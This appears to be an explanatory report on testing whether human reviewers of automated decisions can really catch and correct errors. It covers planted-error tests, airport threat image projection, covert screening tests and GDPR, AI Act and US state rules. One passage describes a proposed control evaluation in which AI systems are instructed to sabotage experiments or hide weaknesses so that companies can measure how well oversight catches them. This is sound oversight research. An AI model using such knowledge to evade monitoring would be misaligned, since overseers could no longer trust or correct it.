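On all of these accounts, a supervisor who never intervenes can still be in control. Whether she is depends on what would happen if something went wrong. If her purpose is to correct errors, she would have to notice the error, judge correctly that it was one, be willing to object, act in time, and be obeyed. These conditions are close to the ones for real decision-making listed at the start, but they describe what she would do with a wrong output.

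Her catch rate is the product of the five probabilities, if each is measured only among the errors that passed the previous steps. Someone with a 90 per cent chance at every step catches only 59 per cent of errors, and someone with an 80 per cent chance catches only 33 per cent.

Suppose two officers each handle 500 recommendations in a month and override none. Their software is wrong in 1 case in 2,000, so each officer has a 78 per cent chance of receiving no wrong recommendations that month. The figures below are invented, but the circumstances all resemble ones described earlier.

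| If a recommendation were wrong | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| She would notice | 95%. She opens the claimant's documents. | 30%. She reads the software's summary. |
| She would judge correctly | 90%. She knows the rules well. | 90%. She had the same training. |
| She would be willing to object | 95%. Her office checks approvals as often as overrides. | 50%. She has a target for agreement. |
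| She would act in time | 100%. Letters wait for her signature. | 80%. Some letters go out before she reaches them. |
| Her office would obey | 100%. Her decision takes effect. | 90%. A manager sometimes reverses it. |
| Catch rate | 81% | 10% |

Now suppose a faulty update makes 50 of the next 500 recommendations wrong. Officer A would stop about 41 of them and officer B about 5. No one could have predicted this difference from their records for the previous month.

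The conditions also show why a single reform may achieve less than expected. If B's office gave her the claimants' documents and she noticed errors as often as A, her catch rate would rise only to about 31 per cent, because she would still let through half of the errors she recognised to protect her target. If the office also removed the target and she became as willing to object as A, the rate would rise to about 58 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from letters being sent too early and a manager reversing her decisions, which training or courage on her part would not fix.

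## How can the ability to intervene be tested directly?

Ten wrong recommendations would probably be enough to tell officer A from officer B, because A would stop about eight and B about one. Their office can plant these errors and count how many each officer catches, without waiting for the software to fail.

### Planting errors step by step

The benefits office could run the test like this:

1. An expert collects 20 old claims that the software got wrong and confirms the right answer for each.
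2. The office changes the names and dates and makes sure the file contains whatever an officer would need to spot the mistake.
3. A computer slips the claims into the officer's normal work at random times over several weeks, so that the test includes busy days and Friday afternoons.
4. The software records her decision, how long she took and which documents she opened. It holds back any letter, so a missed error affects nobody.
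5. The office tells her which claims were tests and divides the number she overrode by 20 to get her catch rate.

The test also needs some correct recommendations that look odd, to measure the reviewer's false override rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1.

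Suppose the officer catches 18 of her 20 planted errors, or 90 per cent. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases, gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, this is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70 to 97 per cent. She might therefore miss anywhere from 3 to 30 errors in 100. If she caught 90 of 100, the range would narrow to about 83 to 94 per cent. An office with ten officers could plant ten errors for each and get a fairly precise figure for the team, but the average could be good even if one officer caught nothing.

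### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used this method. Security screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, and Threat Image Projection (TIP) software adds a stored picture of a threat to between 1 and 4 per cent of the images. The contractor QinetiQ reports in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the British scheme for more than 20 years.

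In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how threat image projection works. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether she has found a fake. If she has, she examines the image of the bag again with the fake removed. If there was no fake, staff inspect the bag itself. The system records each fake as caught or missed.

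TIP shows what happens when an employer plants errors in everyday work for years. It can't show how strongly a machine's recommendation would sway these screeners, because they read the images without one.

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones, since some fakes are much harder to spot than others. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. At that level, 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, by which time 82 per cent of the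 screeners had seen too few.

The number rose because screeners caught more and more of the fakes, which made their scores more alike. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest fakes when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate is too low need extra training, and at many airports they must pass a test on reading X-ray images before they can return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to these scores. At this airport, many scores in the last half-year were too imprecise to justify that.

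TIP has also helped show how long people can concentrate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to catch fewer fakes after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2 per cent at first and then more quickly. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

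The best-known flaw is that some fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the fakes placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those in bags.

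A screener who learns to look for these flaws could score well and still miss a real bomb. However, the effect seems small. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025) found that fakes lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of fakes instead of 11.7 per cent. Fakes that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to detect.

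The TIP data from the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also lacked usable figures on false alarms. Some TIP systems solve this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, which also lets staff remove unrealistic images in advance.

### Smuggling real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a prohibited object through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the TIP scores with 1,184 of these tests at the same airport, in which screeners found 79 per cent of the objects hidden in bags. Screeners who were better at catching fakes were also better at catching real objects. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50 per cent higher odds of success, enough to raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent.

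Screeners scored higher on TIP than in the covert tests. A screener who catches 90 per cent of the fake weapons will probably catch a smaller share of real ones, so TIP scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many weapons will get through.

Covert tests in the United States had much worse results. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported leaked findings from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who patted him down did not find the fake bomb taped to his back.

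Three catches in 70 tests give a catch rate of about 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 12 per cent. Even 12 per cent is very low. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that the inspector general told Congress that the auditors who did the smuggling had no specialised background or training. The 2015 result therefore cannot be explained by the argument the head of the TSA made in 2013, that the agency's own testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

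This result and that of the next round are weaker evidence about individual screeners than a TIP score is, because a test can fail through bad equipment or procedures. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source whether the failure rate in the next round was 80 per cent, and the source said they were "in the ballpark". If the two rounds were equally difficult, the catch rate rose from about 4 to about 20 per cent.

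Official publications since then have given no rates. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) and *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) are short public summaries of the inspector general's tests. Both report weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures, but the details remain secret.

Another report, from November 2025, raised concerns about letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* says DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA's formal response. DHS and the TSA call the report misleading and say they have made the recommended changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They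 also cite more than 1,000 tests of their own. Without published catch rates, outsiders can't tell whether screening has improved since 2015.

Tests that an organisation runs on itself deserve some suspicion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the TSA had found the results of one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable and probably too good. Zenko explains that staff did better when local TSA officials ran the tests than when an outside contractor did. Smaller airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. Defense Daily described an earlier case in which a TSA message to staff revealed what some covert testers looked like and how they had altered their boarding passes.

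A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. TSA headquarters did not require airports to carry out the recommendations from these tests and did not track whether they had. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) cites a 2019 audit which found that nine weaknesses exposed by undercover tests were still formally unresolved in September 2018.

### Objections to planted errors

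Planting errors makes mistakes more common, which may make reviewers more careful than usual. Suppose the benefits software is wrong in 1 per cent of claims, and the office plants 10 errors among 1,000 claims each week. The officer now sees twice as many errors. Like the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, she may check more when errors seem more frequent, in which case the test would overstate her usual catch rate.

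An office can accept this effect and plant errors permanently, as airports do. The extra care then becomes part of her normal work, and the measured rate applies as long as the programme continues. An office that wants to know how she performs without the programme has to plant errors rarely. One a week would barely change what she sees, but it would take almost two years to plant 100.

The objection that planted errors may not resemble real failures is harder to answer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made up only of wrong figures would not have revealed this weakness. The human experts in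 *EduPanel* also did worse on omissions, catching 40 per cent of the cases where the AI had missed something and 51 per cent of those where it had reported something that was not there.

The office can reduce the problem by copying errors it has found in real claims, in the same proportions. That still leaves out any kind of error nobody has noticed yet. Litvak likewise doesn't know how his errors compare with those in published papers.

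Planting errors in live medical or legal work could also hurt someone. Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues sent some messages without correcting the planted errors, and a lawyer could likewise file a brief with a planted false citation. The usual safeguard is a barrier after the reviewer's decision, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

A barrier makes the test safer but less complete, because nobody learns whether an objection would have taken effect. The office could block only the approvals, so that if the officer rejects a planted error, her objection goes through the normal channels and the office can see whether a manager reverses it. But software faults could still let a planted error through, so a hospital may prefer to use old cases in a separate session. People may do better there than in their normal work, as the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues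 did.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for companies that use AI to develop AI. Each company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a sealed copy of its workplace, then report the share of attempts that its oversight caught. The paper acknowledges that the sealed copy reduces realism, and that companies with good results may be the ones that publish them.

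### Other ways to test control

Each of the following tests covers some of the steps between a wrong output and a successful correction.

| Test | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Noticing an error, judging it correctly and being willing to object | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review of approvals | The same steps, with real errors | Errors that the second reviewer misses too |
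| Withheld recommendations | Competence without the machine | Willingness to contradict it |
| Altered recommendations | Independence from the machine | Whether the reviewer's own view is right |
| Timed stop drill | Authority and the ability to act in time | Noticing that something is wrong |
| Audit of outcomes | Whether the whole arrangement prevents harm | Which step failed, and outcomes that nobody can observe |

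Suppose the benefits officer overrides 30 of 1,000 claims, and 25 of those overrides are right. In a blind second review, a colleague redoes a random 200 of the other 970 without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision, and finds 8 mistakes. That suggests about 39 mistakes among all 970, so the officer caught 25 of about 64 errors, or 39 per cent. Because the sample contained only 8 mistakes, her true catch rate could be from about 25 to 56 per cent. At 15 minutes per claim, the review would take 50 hours. It would miss errors that depend on information neither officer could see in the file, such as a protected address.

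Withholding recommendations at random shows whether the officer and the software do better together than either does alone. Gaube and colleagues call such an improvement "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding standard of oversight, above spotting errors and taking over when the system fails. If the officer gets 80 per cent of claims right alone, the software gets 90 per cent and the two together get 88 per cent, her review is making the results worse.

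The office can measure how much recommendations sway her by altering them. It could take 200 closed claims that experts consider evenly balanced and toss a coin to decide which recommendation to show for each, much as Herdagdelen and colleagues did with their coding agent. If she grants 85 of 100 claims marked "grant" and 25 of 100 marked "refuse", the recommendation determines the outcome in at least roughly 60 per cent of cases. Using live claims would be hard to justify, because a coin toss would then affect whether someone could pay the rent.

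In a stop drill, a supervisor signals for the system to stop and measures how long it takes to stop safely. If the benefits software sends 300 letters an hour and the last one leaves 40 minutes after the signal, 200 letters have gone out after they should have stopped. The drill would expose a broken override button immediately. It should also test whatever replaces the software, since stopping the software is of little use if nobody can process claims by hand.

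An audit of outcomes looks at what happened afterward, such as appeals, injuries or faults in finished work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests comparing the share of AI-written code that turns out to have defects at different levels of human review. If carefully reviewed code has as many defects as unreviewed code, the review may be useless, or the company may have sent its hardest code to its most careful reviewers. Randomly assigning code to different levels of review would help distinguish these explanations.

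### Should such tests be compulsory?

Many countries legally require threat image projection (TIP) in aviation security, which shows that a regulator can demand planted errors in everyday work and attach consequences to the results.

For AI, most of the pressure to test human oversight directly has so far come from proposals. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems are used. Under this proposal, an organisation could not use a system in the form tested if oversight could not prevent its biases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise calls for "explicit tests of reviewing power" in place of assurances that a human is involved.

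The Act's article on human oversight, as adopted, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override and stop them, but it does not prescribe a trial to prove that people would do so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts can establish whether the human fallback is real.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why regulators may prefer checklists to trials. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have been trained and that there is a stop button. A proper trial needs people who know how to run experiments, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Small businesses could find this very expensive. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a trial when the checklist result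 is unclear. However, a trained reviewer with a stop button could clearly pass the checklist despite having no time to read the files, and no trial would follow.

In *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether reviewers will disagree with the AI. The ICO lists this among the "options to consider", whereas it lists keeping a log of overrides among the ways to meet its expectations.

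## How does the law tell real human involvement from a formality?

An organisation can gain a legal advantage by involving a person before its software's decision becomes final. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or welfare claim can have such an effect. Organisations may make these decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. They must then provide safeguards, which usually include a chance to contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

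The word "solely" offers a way around these limits. If a lender's software rejects an application and an employee clicks "confirm", the lender can argue that a person made the decision. Regulators and courts therefore have to decide how much the employee must contribute before her involvement counts.

### The European regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities set out a test in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and their requirement that oversight be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The decision still counts as solely automated if the reviewer routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing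 the result.

The guidelines set no minimum override rate. Authority and competence depend on what the reviewer could do, so a count of overrides is only indirect evidence of them. A log with several reversals is good evidence that the reviewer had authority, but a log without any doesn't show whether they had it. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage, so a regulator can ask for more than a count.

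Under the Dutch authority's 2025 consultation draft, considering "all the relevant data" means that assessors must be able to judge whether facts outside the algorithm matter. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. An assessor who saw only the clocking-in times could still override the algorithm, but only by guessing that he had a good reason to be late.

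Even frequent overrides may not reflect independent judgement. In another of the draft's examples, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Assessors following that instruction might overturn many recommendations to pay, which would give them a high override rate. The authority adds that more human discretion is not always better, since assessors have biases of their own.

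The EDPS paper of September 2025 uses a different standard, though it says it does not offer a legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The bail judges would probably pass the guidelines' test, because they had the authority to decide and used it, but most of them would fail the EDPS's, because their decisions were worse than the software's. A careful reviewer of a machine that made no mistakes would also fail it, since she would have nothing to improve. The EDPS's definition suits an organisation that wants fewer errors, but Article 22 is about whether a person took part in the decision, regardless of how well she decided.

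The EDPS also recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone. The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. As with VioGén, this does not show that they deferred to it, because they might often have reached the same conclusion unaided.

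### A credit score that counted as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it declined to give details, arguing partly that the bank had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank, which made the formal decision, did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have had to tell her.

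According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That is an agreement rate, but only for unfavourable scores, and the restriction matters. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with these results:

| SCHUFA score | Applications | Loans refused | Loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Good | 800 | 240 | 560 |

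If a good score counts as a recommendation to lend, the bank departs from the score in 242 cases, or 24 per cent, mostly because applicants with good scores earn too little. An applicant with a low score has a 1 per cent chance of a loan, but the overall override rate doesn't show this, and it makes the bank's staff seem to exercise a lot of judgement.

The judgment does not require proof that bank staff were careless, so it could apply even if a loan officer thinks hard about every low score but still refuses almost everyone who has one. The Court left open how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the ruling applies, and it set no percentage.

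### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's blocking of the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown enough about who these employees were and what they had done. It described the human involvement as little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied.

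In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court applied the same rules to scores for drivers' earnings and their probability of committing fraud. The scores affected the work and fares drivers received, and Ola had to explain how it used them.

The two Uber rulings show how much depends on the evidence a court demands. Records of drivers whom the software had flagged and the team had cleared would probably have helped Uber by showing that the team could disagree with the software. But to show that someone had properly considered the cases of the drivers who sued, Uber would have needed notes from those cases.

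### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and welfare claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Unlike Article 22, Article 14 does not determine whether a person made the decision. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

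Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. A provider could presumably comply by putting a warning in the manual, which would not show whether anyone catches more errors.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would then miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second always copied the first, they would miss 40 per cent, so the benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two judging independently.

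These duties were meant to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, organisations will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The logs may include overrides, but the Act sets no target for overrides.

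### Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

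The Act also lets organisations make many more decisions without a human. If they do not use sensitive data, such as health records, they generally need only tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An organisation therefore has less reason to use a token reviewer for the initial decision, but a token reviewer could still handle the complaints.

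California's rules apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, explains that they cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
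- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This test is close to the European regulators' and creates the same temptation. A business whose reviewer meets all three conditions escapes the rules for that decision. Otherwise, it generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026) advises companies to have "defensible documentation" before the rules take effect. Training certificates and job descriptions could document the first and third conditions, but only records of actual cases could document the second.

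### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's test is how much the technology influences a decision, not how involved the person is. The state's law, which according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* replaces one passed in 2024, covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If a careful loan officer gives real weight to a score, her employer could therefore fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

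In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to define a trivial factor. Under the first, the output's effect had to be "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and an employer could point to a judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. Under the second, other information had to play a significantly larger role than the output. An employer could show this with evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and expertise to act on it. The department chose the second standard, which the law blog Byte Back (2026) expected to be easier for employers to meet.

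The first standard would have favoured better evidence, because someone who completes a review after seeing the output may only justify what the machine suggested. The analysts who repeated the arguments of Anthropic's opinionated coding agent could have written notes that looked like an independent review.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which a score, rank or recommendation is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In an example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. The employer cannot rebut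 it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

An employer's evidence can include proof that the reviewer had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. Workload is therefore relevant, because the employer's own staffing records could show that the reviewer did not have that time.

An employer can also point to a decision that was inconsistent with the output. This is the closest any of these laws comes to counting overrides, although it concerns a single decision and not a rate. The software can still influence a decision that disagrees with its output. If a manager rejects the first name on a list of 200 and hires the third, the ranking may still be why she never considered the 195 candidates below the top five.

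The presumption determines only whether the law applies. If it does, a rejected candidate is entitled to an explanation within 30 days and can request a human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined a meaningful review as one that "could change" the outcome, which is a test of dispositional control. It required the company to protect reviewers from retaliation and to record who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence and for what reasons. Reviewers had to give written reasons whether they approved or overrode a decision, so the paperwork would not have discouraged overriding more than approving.

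The same draft stated that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". That is too generous, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse half of her cases. The draft also seems too lenient in an example where a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that his credit score was below the cut-off. She need not look at any other evidence, so the refusal can stand without anyone considering whether the customer's case is unusual.

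Companies must provide a review only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when companies can decline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney notes that the rules are not yet final. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

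### What evidence would each law accept?

Of these laws, only Colorado's comes with a list of evidence that can show independent judgement. The other rows in the table follow from the wording of each law's test.

| Law | What matters | Useful evidence | What overrides could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the reviewer had real influence | Her powers and training, the files she read, her reasons in the case | That she could change outcomes and sometimes did |
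| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether people can understand, disregard and stop the system | Design documents, instructions, training records, logs | That the override function works |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Whether human involvement was meaningful | As for Article 22, with an account of how much depended on profiling | The same as for Article 22 |
| California's rules | Whether the reviewer understood the output, analysed it with other information and had authority | Training records, case notes, written authority | Authority, but not analysis |
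| Colorado's rules | Whether other information played a much larger role than the output | Case notes, time available, authority, expertise | Independence in the case where she disagreed |

Suppose a loan officer spends 15 minutes on an application, sees a low score among the documents, and refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low. In California, her work would probably count as human involvement. In Colorado, her employer would have to show that the income mattered much more than the score. In the EU, she would probably have made the bank's decision herself, but the company that produced the score could still fall under Article 22 if the bank drew strongly on its scores. None of these answers depends on how often she overrode scores that month.

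### Would a minimum override rate work?

A regulator could avoid these arguments by setting a minimum override rate. For example, it could treat an office's decisions as automated unless staff overrode at least 5 per cent of recommendations. The table shows what this would mean for an officer with 1,000 claims, who would need 50 overrides.

| Wrong recommendations | Overrides by a perfect reviewer | Result of the 5 per cent rule |
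|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | She has to overturn 40 correct recommendations to pass. |
| 50 | 50 | She passes without changing how she works. |
| 200 | 200 | A colleague who misses 150 errors can also pass. |

With the most accurate machine, the rule would produce 40 wrong decisions, four times as many as if nobody had reviewed the claims. In practice, the officer would probably meet the target by making harmless changes that do nothing for the claimants, such as moving a start date by a day.

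The regulator could instead tie the minimum to the machine's error rate, and require staff to override at least half as many recommendations as the machine gets wrong. An office that fell short would be catching less than half of the errors. But an office could still pass by overriding at random, so the regulator would also have to check which overrides were right. It would then know what share of the errors staff caught, and would no longer need a minimum override rate.

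A test without numbers has the opposite weakness, because an organisation can produce a policy, a training certificate and a job description that gives the reviewer full authority, even if she approves every case in seconds. Uber's drivers got a court to question the company's description of its process, but most people who lose a loan or a job offer will never sue.

A rebuttable presumption is a compromise, because a suspicious pattern obliges the organisation to produce better evidence. Colorado's drafts applied one when the decision-maker had seen the output and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion, so in Crenshaw's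 view it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

The objection is right that agreement in a single case proves very little. Suppose each loan application has two possible answers, and a loan officer and the software are each right about 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Even if she never looks at the software's answer, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An officer who copies the software will agree with it in 100 per cent of cases, so a single agreement is only weak evidence of copying.

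A run of agreements is more informative, but how much more depends on the work. The independent officer has about a 2 per cent chance of agreeing with the software 20 times in a row. If she and the software were each right 99 per cent of the time, the chance would be 67 per cent. A regulator that treated the same length of run as a sign of copying in every workplace would therefore wrongly suspect the most accurate reviewers.

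The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, no longer seem to make agreement with the output a condition of the presumption. Seeing the output is enough to trigger it, and disagreement now counts as evidence against influence. This removes the wording that Crenshaw attacked, but it also means that more decisions start under the presumption.

Under a presumption, an accurate reviewer has to spend time documenting her work. If notes took two minutes per case, 1,000 cases would require about 33 hours, most of a working week. Software that records which documents she opened would reduce that time, although it could not show what she thought about them.

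Britain could still set a numerical threshold for override rates without a new act, because the 2025 Act lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. It would be safer to treat a low override rate as a reason to inspect an office than to make it part of the legal definition. Inspectors could start with the offices whose override rates are furthest below their software's measured error rates, and re-examine a random sample of the decisions that staff approved.
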